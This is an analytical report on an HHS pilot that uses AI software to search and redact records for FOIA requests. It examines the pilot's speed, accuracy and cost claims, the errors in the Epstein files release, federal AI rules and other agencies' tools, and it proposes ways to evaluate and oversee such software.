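The pilot system's reasons could be a good first draft of a Vaughn index, because HHS would already have an explanation for each redaction. But they could not justify the redactions on their own, because agencies support a Vaughn index with a declaration, signed under penalty of perjury, from an official who knows how staff handled the records. A language model can't sign one, so an official would have to check the reasons and adopt them, and would struggle to defend any that were wrong or identical across hundreds of pages.

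HHS could also give the court different reasons from the ones the system recorded, since the judge decides whether an exemption applies, not whether the first reviewer reasoned well. Requesters would therefore have a motive to ask for the system's reasons, which might show, for example, that it had called a paragraph factual when HHS later defended withholding it as advice.

Requesters can probably ask for the Anata suite's logs. FOIA covers records that an agency created or obtained and that it controls, and the suite keeps its logs in the department's cloud account. *Shapiro v. Department of Justice* (2016) also provides a precedent for requesting files about FOIA processing. In that case, a federal judge in Washington rejected the FBI's blanket refusal to release notes on how it had handled earlier requests.

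HHS could still withhold any protected text that the reasons quote, and it might argue under Exemption 5 that a suggestion is part of its internal deliberation. It can also release the reasons only if they exist when someone requests them. Ramzanali and Mullins (2026), in *Federal Employees’ AI Prompts Are Records … in Narrow Circumstances*, warn that agencies effectively shield their decisions from oversight if they do not create records of their dealings with AI. HHS logs the suite's suggestions for 18 months but does not say whether it keeps the reasons with them.

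### Release errors in the Epstein files

The Justice Department's release of its files on Jeffrey Epstein, the financier and sex offender, shows that two levels of human review can still result in missed and disputed redactions. The department released the files under the Epstein Files Transparency Act, not FOIA. The act, which Trump signed on November 19, 2025, gave the department 30 days to publish nearly all of its unclassified records on Epstein and his associates. The department could withhold material on only five grounds, such as protecting victims' identities, and had to publish a written justification for its redactions. It eventually released about 3.5 million pages.

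Bloomberg Government's *DOJ’s Epstein Files Staffing Surge Beset by ‘Very Rocky Start’* reported plans to divert 400 attorneys to the Justice Department's review of the Epstein files. In its *Attorney Review Protocol for Epstein Files* (2026), a memo dated January 4, the department told reviewers that protecting victims' information was of "paramount importance". Second-level reviewers included privacy specialists. The department told Congress that these reviewers reported common errors and over-redactions to first-level reviewers so that they could correct other files.

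The department still exposed victims. On February 2, it acknowledged that "several thousands of documents and media" might have included information identifying them, and it took the files down. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2026), the victims' lawyers told another court that the disclosures had begun with the December 20 release, that victims now feared for their safety, and that the harm was irreversible.

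Katie Phang, a lawyer and journalist, sued in April 2026 over what the department had withheld. She challenged redactions of senders' and recipients' names in eight emails and of possible co-conspirators' names in two other documents. On June 25, Judge Emmet Sullivan granted her request for a preliminary injunction, which required the department to release the ten documents without those redactions or explain why not.

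The Justice Department at first defended the redactions as appropriate, according to ABC News' *DOJ declines to turn over additional Epstein files, says redactions were appropriate* (2026). Ms. Magazine's *Todd Blanche Confirmed as Attorney General* (2026) reported that the department later gave the judge unredacted copies of the ten documents to read in private and admitted that it had mistakenly blacked out one of Epstein's own email addresses. The department continued to defend nearly all of the other redactions.

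Other records never reached redaction. The department set aside foreign-language documents because first-level reviewers could not tell whether they were relevant. Sullivan rejected that explanation in September, and in October an appeals court refused to pause the order to begin reviewing the documents, according to The Dispute Index's *Phang v. Blanche* (2026).

The review protocol had a similar gap for English documents. In *The Justice Department Wrote Down How to Make the Epstein Files Disappear*, a critical blog post that quotes the protocol, Rye (2026) points out that reviewers who tagged a document as a duplicate or non-responsive moved on without redacting it. Without a redaction, there was no written justification for leaving the document out. Reviewers were instructed in a footnote to treat victims' school and immunization records as non-responsive. Rye accepts that such records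 need protection but argues that redacting or withholding them under the law's privacy ground would have left a public account of the decision.

A Vaughn index covers what an agency withholds from responsive records, so FOIA requesters would not normally find in it a record that HHS's software wrongly labels as irrelevant. HHS could reduce this risk by keeping a list of the records that staff rejected and the reason for each.

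### The filing about AI software

In a declaration filed in Phang's case in November 2026, the Justice Department identified the review software as Everlaw, a platform for reviewing legal documents. Phang wrote on Substack that the department had admitted using "AI software to redact & withhold documents". Everlaw offers generative AI tools, but according to Raw Story's *DOJ’s 'egregious' Jeffrey Epstein redactions flagged by legal expert* (2026), it was unclear whether reviewers had used them for the parts of the process that Phang discussed.

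Nothing in these accounts shows that AI caused either the exposure of victims or the mistaken redaction of Epstein's email address. Ordinary software or tired lawyers could have caused both. For example, the reviewers' instructions included how to apply redactions in batches, and a batch command to redact every email address would have redacted Epstein's too.

The declaration may not settle the matter. Michael Popok, a trial lawyer and podcast host, argued that the Justice Department's chief technology officer had not sworn to it under penalty of perjury, although Raw Story's earlier article had called it a sworn declaration. Raw Story's *Buried detail in Trump DOJ’s Epstein declaration renders it 'worthless'* (2026) also reported Popok's complaint that the administrative record, which is supposed to show how the department made its decisions, ran to a page and a half and left out nine training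 videos for reviewers.

The Justice Department also argues that the Epstein law gives Phang no right to sue. A FOIA requester would not face that objection, because FOIA expressly lets requesters go to court. If someone sues HHS over a redaction from the pilot, the department will have to defend the redaction, and the judge may also want to know what the software suggested and what the analyst changed.

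## What the published speed and accuracy figures show

HHS gives volumes and times for four jobs the pilot system has done, two on ordinary pages and two on spreadsheets. The speeds in the last column are calculated from HHS's figures.

| Records | Time | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| 13,089 pages in 1,102 documents | 8 hours 4 minutes | About 1,620 pages an hour |
| 44,811 pages in 13,456 documents | 19 hours 16 minutes | About 2,326 pages an hour |
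| 17,457 spreadsheet cells | 2 minutes 29 seconds | About 117 cells a second |
| 231,457 spreadsheet cells | "a few days" | About 0.9 cells a second, if the job took three full days |

The page speeds are believable because software can send many pages to a language model at once. They depend partly on how much computing power HHS pays for, and they are little evidence of whether the redactions are right.

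In the first job, the software applied 148,813 redactions, about 11 a page. That rate would be reasonable for a list of patients, where every line has a name, a birth date and an identifying number, but suspiciously high for ordinary office email. HHS does not identify the records or explain whether a blacked-out paragraph counts as one redaction or as one for each line. It gives no redaction count for the second job, which went about 43 percent faster. The documents in that job averaged about three pages, compared with 12 in the first, and may have needed less redaction.

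The larger spreadsheet job was far slower than the smaller one. At the smaller job's speed of 117 cells a second, the software would have finished the larger job's 231,457 cells in 33 minutes. If the larger job ran for three days, it was about 130 times slower. Long cells could explain the difference. HHS says some contained narratives of more than 1,100 words, or roughly two pages. If the average cell held about 0.7 pages of text, the software would have taken three days at its speed on ordinary pages. But the time could also include crashes, reruns or human checks. HHS describes both jobs under the heading "Weeks of work done in less than an hour", which can only apply to the smaller one.

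Counting cells also makes a job sound large. A spreadsheet with 17,457 cells and 20 columns has about 870 rows. The FDA's *Defendant's Brief in Advance of Scheduling Conference* (2021) proposed counting 20 rows as one page, which would make this spreadsheet 44 pages long. By 2023 the FDA was counting 40 rows as a page, which would make it 22 pages. One person could probably review 22 to 44 pages of short entries in about a day, so "weeks of work" makes sense only if many cells contained long passages.

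### An error rate under 5 percent

HHS writes that records submitted for its review have so far met "the highest accuracy standard (<5% error rate)". It does not name the standard or define an error.

A 5 percent error rate in the batch of 13,089 pages would mean errors in about 7,440 redactions, 650 pages or 55 documents, depending on which unit the rate counts. With 11 redactions on a typical page, a 5 percent error rate per redaction would put at least one error on about 44 percent of pages, assuming that the errors were scattered evenly. To keep errors off 95 percent of pages, the software would have to get fewer than one redaction in 200 wrong, so a 5 percent rate per page would be much more impressive than the same rate per redaction. The true rate could be well under 5 percent, since HHS gives only an upper limit.

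Which mistakes HHS counted matters just as much. One easy method is to count the proposed redactions that reviewers rejected. An error rate under 5 percent would then mean a precision above 95 percent, but it would leave out every passage the software failed to mark. Suppose the first batch contained 160,000 passages HHS should have withheld and 95 percent of the 148,813 redactions were correct. The software would have covered about 141,000 of the protected passages, for a recall of 88 percent, and left almost 19,000 visible. If HHS counted only missed redactions instead, the rate would not measure over-redaction.

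HHS also does not say who judged the errors. If the analysts who approved the suggestions also counted the errors, the count includes only the mistakes they noticed, so automation bias would make the software look more accurate than it is.

If contractors corrected the software's work before submitting it to HHS, the error rate measures the software and the contractors together. It would be useful for judging the whole process, but it would not show how accurate the software is on its own or how much HHS could safely reduce the contractors' checks.

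HHS gives no error rate for people working without the software. A 5 percent error rate would be an improvement if experienced staff make mistakes on 8 percent of redactions, but if they make mistakes on only 2 percent, the software would be faster and less accurate. The comparison would have to use the same records, because a list of patients is much easier to redact than a policy memo.

### No missed names in the pages checked

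HHS's most specific accuracy claim is that, in the pages people reviewed from the first batch, "not a single name, personal address, or identifying number was left unredacted". HHS does not say how many pages they reviewed or how it chose them.

The number matters because a clean sample can come from a batch with mistakes in it. Suppose that a share *p* of all the pages have a missed name, address or number. A randomly chosen page is clean with probability 1 − *p*, so *n* random pages are all clean with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find how high *p* could plausibly be, statisticians usually look for the value that would produce a clean sample only 5 percent of the time:

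(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

For small values of *p*, the answer is close to 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. This *rule of three*, also used for samples of discarded search results, gives the upper limit of a 95 percent confidence interval for the share of bad pages.

| Random pages checked, all clean | Upper limit | Equivalent number of the 13,089 pages |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 393 |
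| 300 | 1% | 131 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 39 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 13 |

If the sample was 300, the result would be compatible with zero to about 131 pages exposing someone's details. That might be good for a first pass but would be poor for a public website.

The rule applies only if HHS drew the pages at random and each page is a separate test. Pages from one document tend to resemble each other, and software that misses a patient number in the corner of a form will probably miss it on every copy. If the 300 pages reviewed were 25 documents of 12 pages each, reviewers tested only 25 documents, and the upper limit would be about 12 percent of documents, or roughly 130 of the 1,102.

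It also assumes that reviewers notice every missed detail. If they catch only 80 percent, the upper limit for a clean sample of 300 pages rises from 1 percent to 1.25 percent, or about 164 pages.

The claim that the software left no names visible might be a bad sign if taken literally. Federal rules make most civil servants' names and job titles public, and an agency usually has no ground to black out the name of a senior official who signed a letter. If no names were visible, either the records named only private people or the software removed names that HHS should release. HHS probably meant names that qualify for protection. But 11 redactions a page would be consistent with software that blacks out every name it finds, so HHS would need to publish the number of names wrongly redacted as well as the number missed.

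The claim also covers only the easier kinds of personal information, not trade secrets, internal advice or indirect clues to someone's identity.

### How long people take

HHS doesn't say how long manual review of the first batch would have taken, only that it would have required "voluminous reviewer-days". The best public baseline comes from the FDA. Brockner Ryan (2023), the head of one of the agency's FOIA branches, told a federal court in *Declaration of Beth Brockner Ryan* that her staff typically need about eight minutes a page. The court was deciding how quickly the FDA should release millions of pages on the Moderna and Pfizer COVID-19 vaccines.

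At eight minutes a page, one person would need about 1,745 hours, or 44 working weeks, to process the 13,089 pages. The software took eight hours, but the two figures cover different work. The FDA's eight minutes also include collecting the records, checking online whether a company's information is already public, consulting other offices and agencies, legal review and a final quality check. Software that proposes redactions leaves much of this work to people.

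The estimate may also be high, because the FDA gave it while arguing for a slower schedule. In the earlier Pfizer case, the FDA had used the same estimate of eight minutes a page to support a long-run minimum of 500 pages a month, or only 67 hours of work. The judge ordered 55,000 pages a month instead. The FDA hired contractors, moved staff from other requests and, according to Brockner Ryan, released about 129,000 pages from January through March 2023. By then the equivalent of 18.5 full-time people were working mainly on the case. If each worked 160 hours a month, they averaged about four minutes a page. At that pace, the pilot's first batch would take about 870 hours.

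The type of record makes an even larger difference. For the new lawsuit, the FDA offered to release 16,000 pages of data files a month, 8,000 pages of forms on individual trial participants, or 1,000 pages of the companies' applications. At those rates, HHS's first batch would take less than a month if it consisted of data files and 13 months if it consisted of applications. Without knowing what was in the batch, nobody outside HHS can calculate how much time the software saved.

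The Office of the Secretary, where HHS placed the pilot, has its own slow cases. In September 2022, a requester asked it for four officials' records mentioning early COVID-19 treatment, hydroxychloroquine or the antiviral drug remdesivir. In May 2025, HHS sent its fourteenth partial response, for which it had reviewed 497 pages (HHS, 2025). It had reviewed 517 for the ninth. At 500 pages each, 13,089 pages would take about 26 installments.

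### From processing to release

The eight hours in HHS's first example end when the software finishes marking the pages. Under HHS's rule, a person must then approve all 148,813 redactions. If an analyst spends five seconds on each, the review takes about 207 hours, about 26 times as long as the software took.

An analyst can recognize a Social Security number in five seconds, but Exemptions 4 and 5 often require looking for facts outside the record, which takes longer. The same patient's name may appear 200 times, though, and an analyst would save time if they could approve all 200 redactions at once. At 30 seconds a redaction, the checking would take about 1,240 hours. At 42 seconds, it would take as long as the whole job would under the FDA's eight-minute estimate.

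Someone also has to read the unmarked text for missed redactions, which adds 218 hours at an assumed minute a page. With five-second checks, the total is about 425 hours, a quarter of the time implied by the FDA's estimate and half the time implied by its faster pace in early 2023. This would be a substantial saving, though much smaller than a comparison of eight hours with 1,745 suggests.

A shorter review may shorten a requester's wait by much more or much less than the hours saved. Suppose a request takes 300 days, with 230 spent waiting for a reviewer, ten in the first review and 60 waiting for a company and another agency to respond. Finishing the first review in one day saves this requester only nine days. But if every request ahead of it also moves faster, the 230-day wait could fall sharply, though the 60-day wait would stay the same.

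The software could help most with lawsuits. The Office of the Secretary had 100 active FOIA cases when HHS wrote its spring report. If each required 500 pages a month, staff would have to process 50,000 pages a month. At eight minutes a page, that would take about 6,700 hours, or more than 40 people working full time. The pilot system could make a first pass through the same pages in less than a day. HHS would still need enough analysts to check the results. Otherwise, the backlog would move from the first review to the second, and requesters would not notice a difference.

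### The claimed savings

HHS writes that the system will save "millions of dollars in programmatic costs over time". HHS does not say how many millions, over how many years, or whether it subtracted the cost of the software. When the Justice Department asked agencies to estimate the time and money such technology had saved them, HHS described the pilot in its spring report but gave no estimate.

If the pilot runs on Anata's software, it has to save at least $3,678,300, the amount HigherGov (2025) lists for the contract, to cover its cost. That is 5.6 percent of the $66.1 million that Blutstein says the whole department spent on processing FOIA requests in fiscal 2024. HHS also spent $14.1 million on FOIA litigation that year, so faster responses could save money by preventing lawsuits.

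Brockner Ryan estimated that six new permanent employees would cost the FDA $1.8 million a year, or $300,000 each. At that rate, the seven-month Anata contract cost the same as employing 12 people for a year. A full year at the same monthly price would cost the same as employing 21. The monthly price might well fall after the pilot, since the first contract probably included setup work. By comparison, HHS had 336 people working full time on FOIA in fiscal 2024 and about 70 more helping part time.

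HHS has also hired outside FOIA analysts. GovForum's *HHS awards $10M FOIA Analyst Services task to Futrend* lists a contract worth about $9.8 million over 54 months. GovForum's *CMS awards $6M FOIA Reduction Plan contract* lists another, worth $6.3 million over five years, for which six companies bid. The price of Anata's contract would pay for about 20 months of work under the first contract or 35 months under the second.

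Whether the software pays for itself depends mainly on how many pages it processes. In the scenario above, it saves between about 450 and 1,320 hours on 13,089 pages. If an hour of staff time costs $144 (the FDA's $300,000 spread over a standard working year), HHS would save between about $65,000 and $190,000 on that batch. To recover the contract price, HHS would have to process between about 250,000 and 750,000 similar pages.

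The FDA's experience in the Pfizer case points to the upper end of that range. The agency expected to spend $3.5 million on contractors through October 2023, and by March it had released about 765,000 pages with their help. Its own employees also did much of the work, so the total cost was higher.

The pilot system could process 750,000 pages in about two weeks of continuous running. This could save millions of dollars if HHS has enough suitable records and its analysts can check the redactions quickly. The two examples that HHS published with page counts total 57,900 pages. HHS may have processed many more, but it has not given a total.

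### What a proper evaluation would measure

HHS could answer most of these questions with records it already has. It would start by drawing separate random samples of emails, medical files, company submissions and other document types, so that thousands of similar forms could not dominate the result.

Two experienced reviewers would then redact each document without seeing the software's marks or each other's. A third would settle their disagreements. HHS would compare the result with the software's original suggestions to measure the software's accuracy, and then with the version its analysts approved to see how many of the software's mistakes they corrected.

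Comparing two independent reviews also gives an estimate of how many protected passages both reviewers missed. Suppose one reviewer finds 90 protected passages, the other finds 80, and 75 appear on both lists. The second reviewer found 75 of the first reviewer's 90, or 83 percent. If that reviewer also found 83 percent of all the protected passages, there are about 80/0.83, or 96, in total. The two lists together contain 95, so both reviewers probably missed about one. The estimate will be too low if some passages are hard for everyone to identify, which is likely with internal advice.

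HHS should report recall and precision separately for each exemption, because the software can do well overall and still do badly on a particular exemption. If 95 percent of the protected passages are personal details and the software finds 99 percent of those, it could miss half of the rest and still have an overall recall of almost 97 percent. A random sample of about 400 protected passages for each exemption would be enough to measure a recall near 90 percent to within about three percentage points. HHS would need more if the passages came from only a few documents.

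HHS could measure time by randomly assigning similar new requests to the pilot or the ordinary process, then recording staff hours and the days until the requester received the final release. Without random assignment, staff might give the software the easy requests and make it look faster than it is. HHS should also report how long the slowest tenth of requests took, since a few very old cases can matter more to requesters than a small change in the average.

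HHS could then compare how often appeals officials and judges reverse redactions from each process. This would take time. HHS had 730 backlogged appeals at the end of fiscal 2024, up from 640 a year earlier, according to Blutstein. Reversals would also reveal only some mistakes, because many requesters never appeal, and a requester who receives a stranger's medical details has no reason to appeal their release. HHS would need to count separately the times it exposed protected information, including cases that the people affected reported.

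HHS did not publish results of this kind in its overview, spring report or privacy assessment. It probably has some, because it planned in July to measure the software's accuracy on real records. It may also have a baseline for ordinary requests, because its *2024 Chief FOIA Officer Report* says the Office of the Secretary had planned to calculate its average processing times. HHS could publish both as totals and percentages without exposing anyone's records.

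## Federal rules, other agencies and proposals for outside checks

HHS decides which of the pilot's results to publish. Federal rules could require it to test the system more thoroughly, but the strictest rules apply only to "high-impact" AI, and the pilot may not qualify.

### The rules for high-impact AI

The rules are in a memo from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that supervises agencies' spending and management. The memo, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, is dated April 3, 2025, and agencies usually cite it as M-25-21. It replaced a memo from the Biden administration. In *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda*, Friedler and Selbst (2026) traced both memos to a decade of advocacy by civil society groups, academics and industry. OMB now urges agencies to adopt AI faster, but it kept some minimum safeguards.

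AI is high-impact when its output is "a principal basis" for a decision or action that significantly affects people's rights or safety, or has a legal or binding effect on them. An agency that uses such AI has to:

- test it before use, in a way that reflects real conditions. If the agency can't inspect the model, it can feed in test records and examine the output.
- write an impact assessment, which covers the expected benefit compared with the existing process, the quality of the data, and the effects on privacy and civil rights.
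- monitor its performance and any harm it causes after launch.
- have people oversee it.
- give people it harms a timely remedy or appeal.

The law firm Wiley's summary, *Trump Administration Revamps Guidance on Federal Use and Procurement of AI*, covers the first three, and *A New Playbook for Federal AI Risk and Regulation* covers the last two. An agency has to stop using any system that doesn't meet the requirements.

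The impact assessment and the appeal would probably add the most to the pilot. The assessment would require HHS to compare the software with its ordinary process, which HHS has not done publicly. FOIA already lets requesters appeal, but it gives no appeal to a patient whose name HHS releases by mistake. OMB's rules would require HHS to offer that patient some remedy too.

Agencies had until April 3, 2026, to document that they were following these practices. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement that would increase risks overall or unacceptably impede critical operations, but the agency must publish a summary of each waiver. OMB states that the memo creates no rights for the public, so a requester could sue HHS under FOIA over a redaction, but not for skipping the tests that might have prevented it.

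The rules do not appear to have changed since the government renamed AI. Dickey noted in *AI by any other name* that the September 2026 order left existing legal definitions in place, and there is no sign that OMB has revised the memo since.

### Whether the pilot counts as high-impact

OMB lists uses of AI that agencies must presume are high-impact unless an official explains in writing why a particular use is not. The health care uses on the list include diagnosing patients and allocating care under public insurance, according to Mondaq's *White House memorandum elaborates on prior executive order*. FOIA processing is not on the list, so HHS has to apply the general definition of high-impact.

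HHS could argue that the pilot is not high-impact because the software only makes suggestions. OMB partly supports this argument by accepting that AI can contribute to an important decision without being a principal basis for it. FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026) reports that the government's personnel office took a similar view of hiring in August 2026, telling agencies that AI that supports the evaluation of job applicants is probably not high-impact.

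But OMB also writes that AI can be high-impact whether or not a person oversees the decision, so whether this software qualifies depends on how much reviewers rely on it. An analyst who reads a memo and checks when the agency made its decision before looking at the software's suggestion uses it as a second opinion. If the analyst approves hundreds of redactions at a few seconds each, the suggestions are in practice a principal basis for withholding.

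The case for treating the software as high-impact is stronger when it scores records for relevance. If it scores a record as irrelevant and nobody reads that record, the score is the only basis for leaving out something the requester may have a legal right to see. HHS should probably treat this step as high-impact unless people read enough of the rejected records to make the decision themselves.

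Even then, HHS might not have to follow the minimum practices, because OMB exempts pilots that meet four conditions. The pilot must be limited in scale and duration. The agency's chief AI officer must certify the pilot, and the agency must track that certification centrally. Where possible, people who interact with the AI must be able to opt in or out, with enough notice to choose. The agency must still follow the minimum practices where practicable.

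The pilot fits some of these conditions better than others. OMB gives no figure for "limited", but HHS was still calling the system a pilot about 14 months after the Anata contract began. In July, HHS estimated that the Anata suite held information about at least a million people. It is unclear whether the chief AI officer has certified the pilot. HHS could easily let requesters choose ordinary processing, but offering a choice to the patients named in the records, whom the suite does not notify, would be much harder.

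OMB also recommends contract terms that bar a company from using government data to train or improve its commercial products without the agency's express permission. HHS's promise about training the Anata suite's AI covers only personal information, so such a term would go further.

### HHS's inventory of its AI

OMB requires most agencies, including HHS, to list their uses of AI at least once a year and post a public version. The exemption for pilots from the safety practices does not apply to this inventory. FedScoop's *HHS’s reported AI uses soar, including pilots to address staff ‘shortage’* found that the department's list grew by 65 percent in 2025 and more than half of the entries were pilots or had not yet launched.

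The few high-impact entries included a planned system at the Administration for Children and Families to verify the identity of adults who want to sponsor unaccompanied children. FedScoop also found an AI agent for responding to FOIA requests at the Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), which funds care for people who have trouble getting it. The agent had not launched. FedScoop did not mention the pilot in the Office of the Secretary, and the pilot's classification remains unclear.

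HHS's inventory is hard to use for this kind of question. The entries have no identification numbers, so a reader can't reliably follow a tool whose name changes, for example if one office calls it FRED and another calls it the Anata suite. Many fields are blank, and only one entry gave the location of the system's privacy assessment. Cody Venzke of the American Civil Liberties Union told FedScoop that this omission "defies the entire point" of writing one. The next inventory should at least cover the pilot's link to agency record systems.

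### The missing Justice Department guidance

The Justice Department advises other agencies on how to apply FOIA, so it would be the natural source of rules about AI and redaction. In 2024 a subcommittee of the FOIA Advisory Committee asked it to write some. Adam Marshall reported in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Pacing FOIA's Frontier* that the department had not done so by September 30, 2026. Marshall is a lawyer who served on the committee and has litigated requests for journalists for more than a decade.

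In February 2026 the Chief FOIA Officers Council, which brings together agencies' senior FOIA officials, invited companies to present technology at a showcase. *Chief FOIA Officer Council issues RFI for tech to improve FOI* (Howard, 2026) described it as heavily focused on AI.

According to Baron and Wilczek, the Office of Government Information Services, the FOIA mediator at the National Archives, wrote in September 2025 that AI can help FOIA professionals but can't replace their judgment about exemptions and foreseeable harm. This general advice is consistent with HHS's promise of human review, but it leaves open how accurate a tool must be, what records of its suggestions an agency must keep, and whether to tell requesters that software proposed a redaction.

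HHS wrote in its spring report that its work with AI follows federal governance principles and that "qualified FOIA professionals" will test and review all AI outputs. Without a standard from OMB or the Justice Department, HHS also decides what counts as passing those tests.

### AI tools for FOIA at other agencies

The Washington Post investigation that mentioned FRED was published on September 26, 2026, and also covered tools at three other departments. The table lists those tools, as Yildirim summarized them, alongside the ones at HHS.

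| Office | Supplier | Task | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customs and Border Protection | Google | Redaction | Acquiring the tool in September 2026 |
| Interior Department | Microsoft | Redaction | In use |
| Justice Department | Veritone | Redaction | In use |
| HHS, Office of the Secretary | Probably Anata, at least for redaction | Search, duplicates, relevance and redaction | Pilot |
| HHS, CMS | CMS and its own technology office | Redaction under Exemptions 4, 6 and 7(C) | Proof of concept |
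| HHS, HRSA | Unclear | Responding to requests | Not launched when HHS compiled its 2025 inventory |
| HHS, NIH | Unclear | Finding and redacting faces in video | Licensed |
| HHS, FDA | Commercial e-discovery companies | Estimating where records are and how many there are | In use |

It is hard to tell how a tool works from its supplier's name. Microsoft, for example, sells both the e-discovery software that CMS uses to search email and products built on language models. The Post found that employees still review the AI's recommendations, so all three outside agencies seem to divide the work between AI and staff as HHS does.

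Yildirim gives no results for those three tools, only the government's expectation that AI will "significantly reduce" processing times. HHS's spring report gave no accuracy figures for the department's other tools either. More figures are available for the pilot than for the alternatives, though the pilot's published figures are incomplete.

The NIH software identifies a face, follows it through a recording and blurs or covers it. Staff can review six videos at once. It is the easiest of these tools to check because a reviewer can see whether a face is still visible without knowing anything about the case. The FDA is also developing tools to redact kinds of records that only it holds, a task that would suit a specialized model.

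The CMS tool may matter most for the pilot's future. OMB requires agencies to share custom-built AI code with each other, with exceptions for contracts, security and privacy. CMS is building its tool itself, so other agencies might be able to use the code free of charge. HHS bought Anata's software on the grounds that Anata had exclusive rights to it, which probably rules out sharing. HHS could run both tools on the same records and compare their results under Exemptions 4 and 6. If the CMS tool performed as well, the department would have a reason to stop paying for Anata's.

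### Rating the risk of each task

Marshall proposes that before agencies adopt AI widely, they decide what they want from it, how they will limit its risks and what they will not do with it. The first part of this framework is to rate the risk of using AI for each FOIA task separately. Marshall uses the European Union AI Act's definition of risk, which combines the probability of harm with its severity.

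Marshall puts three kinds of task at the low end: acknowledging requests, answering questions such as when a response will be ready, and managing documents, including sorting them and removing duplicates. AI is good at these tasks, and mistakes do little damage. Decisions "at the core of FOIA", such as what to withhold, are at the high end. Marshall also says OMB was wrong to leave FOIA processing off its list of presumed high-impact uses.

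A rare error can do more harm than a common one. Suppose the software missed only one protected detail for every 10,000 redactions it made. Over the 148,813 redactions in HHS's first published batch, it would expose about 15 details, and one of them could be the home address of someone hiding from an abuser. If a form letter went to the wrong address one time in 100, errors would be far more frequent, but each would require only an apology and a second letter.

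The next table applies this approach to the pilot. Marshall rated duplicates and put core decisions at the high end. The finer distinctions are based on how each kind of mistake would be discovered.

| Step in the pilot | Worst likely mistake | Who could notice | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grouping duplicates | An analyst reads the same email twice | The analyst | Low |
| Deleting near-duplicates | The only version with a crucial sentence disappears | Almost nobody | Medium to high |
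| Searching record systems | The search misses a mailbox or a project's nickname | A requester who already knows the record exists | Medium |
| Rejecting records as irrelevant | The requester never learns that a responsive record exists | Almost nobody, unless staff sample the rejected records | High |
| Redacting names and numbers | A patient's identity becomes public | An analyst who reads the unmarked text, or the patient, too late | High |
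| Redacting internal advice | The public can't see why the agency acted | The requester, who can see the black box and appeal | High |

Marshall's low rating for removing duplicates holds only if the software groups them and keeps every version.

The ratings also suggest that HHS should move some of its analysts' hours from approving routine redactions to reading a sample of the rejected records, which would probably reduce more harm. HHS promises human approval mainly for the software's suggestions, but wrongly proposed redactions are the mistakes that analysts and requesters are most likely to notice. HHS gives rejected records less attention in its public description, although requesters have almost no way to find out about them.

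In the second part of the framework, agencies would test whether AI serves FOIA's purpose, which Marshall describes as releasing as much non-exempt information as possible, as quickly as possible. An agency could, for example, measure whether requesters get answers sooner after it introduces AI search. A tool has to do well on both speed and disclosure, so one that halved the wait but doubled the wrongful redactions would fail.

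HHS could track the share of pilot requests that end in the full release of the records, a crude measure that already exists. Margaret Kwoka wrote in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Reimagining FOIA's Technology Infrastructure* that fewer than 10 percent of federal requests end this way. A fall in the pilot's share would be a reason to investigate, but it would not prove that the software withholds too much, because the requests might be harder.

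### Secrecy and delay

Yildirim quotes David Cuillier's warning in the Post that AI could become a powerful tool for secrecy. The warning is partly about scale. Officials who want to withhold more information have to persuade dozens of reviewers, some of whom will disagree or interpret the instruction narrowly. With software, they could rewrite one page of guidance or lower one threshold, and the system would immediately apply the change to every request. Reviewers would then see a page already full of redactions, each with a plausible reason.

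The same feature can also favor disclosure. Unlike a habit of caution among reviewers, a written instruction leaves evidence that a requester or judge can ask for. An agency that found it was redacting too much could also correct the problem everywhere at once. Whether the feature favors disclosure depends on who can see the settings and the guidance, and HHS has published neither.

Cuillier supports some uses of AI in FOIA offices. In CJR's *Too many FOIA requests, too little transparency*, he said that AI is especially helpful for searching beyond basic keywords, so that officers find more records. This is consistent with his other comment, because automated redaction, unlike better search, may reduce what the public receives.

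One argument for adopting AI is that the present system works badly. Marshall writes that agencies received about a million more requests in fiscal 2025 than a decade earlier, with a depleted workforce. A simple request to the Education Department took an average of 171 days. Many reporters have given up on using FOIA for work with a shorter deadline than a book. Baron and Wilczek point out that the FDA's proposed schedule for releasing its COVID-19 vaccine records would have run for 55 years. AI may add to the number of requests, because it makes them easier to write.

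Requesters have none of the records while they wait for a response. A reporter covering a drug recall may be better off with 90 percent of the releasable text in a month than with 98 percent in two years. A historian, or someone who needs one particular paragraph for a lawsuit, might prefer to wait. FOIA lets the reporter appeal over the missing text after getting the rest, so a fast but imperfect release is often better if the appeal is quick and a person reads the original page.

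This is a good argument for using AI but a weaker one for replacing staff with it. In its final report in July, the FOIA Advisory Committee (2026) listed staffing and technology together as one priority. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Tackling the Root Causes of Delays for Government Information*, Michele Kimball likewise traced the delays to the government's internal infrastructure. Software can shorten the first review, but HHS still needs people to check the software's output and contact companies.

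### An AI agent for every request

Baron and Wilczek go much further than HHS. They imagine an AI agent, the FOIA AI Liaison, that would handle a request from start to finish. It would help the requester define the request, send it to the right offices, search for records and filter them for exemptions. It would then show the requester samples and explain the redactions. If the requester objected, it could adjust and send more samples before writing the final decision. It would also answer questions during an appeal.

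In March 2026 they knew of no agency that had built such an agent into its FOIA process. HRSA's system may be an early attempt, though its entry in the inventory does not show how much the system would do on its own. HHS's pilot covers the middle steps of their sequence, from search to redaction, but HHS has not described any contact between the software and requesters.

HHS could adopt the samples now, without making the software more autonomous. The idea comes partly from an earlier recommendation by the FOIA Advisory Committee. If a request matched 10,000 pages, an analyst could send the requester 50 of them, with redactions and the reasons for them. The requester might reply that the search had found the wrong project, or that the software was blacking out every employee's name. HHS would learn this before processing the other 9,950 pages.

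Baron and Wilczek expect judging foreseeable harm to be one of the hardest steps, because the AI agent would need to know what is happening outside the file. They think this may be "a bridge too far" for today's AI, but perhaps not for long. They expect that over the coming decades agencies will stop having people review every request and have them audit the process as a whole instead, in what Baron and Wilczek call a "meta" loop.

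They make two arguments in response to the worry about black boxes, systems whose reasoning nobody can fully inspect. The first is that human review is a black box too, since requesters often get late and thin explanations. The second is that courts have accepted machine-learning review in hundreds of lawsuits, with parties rarely asking for a hearing about whether the method was fair. The first argument is reasonable, but the second is less convincing because, unlike parties to a lawsuit, FOIA requesters usually can't demand error rates.

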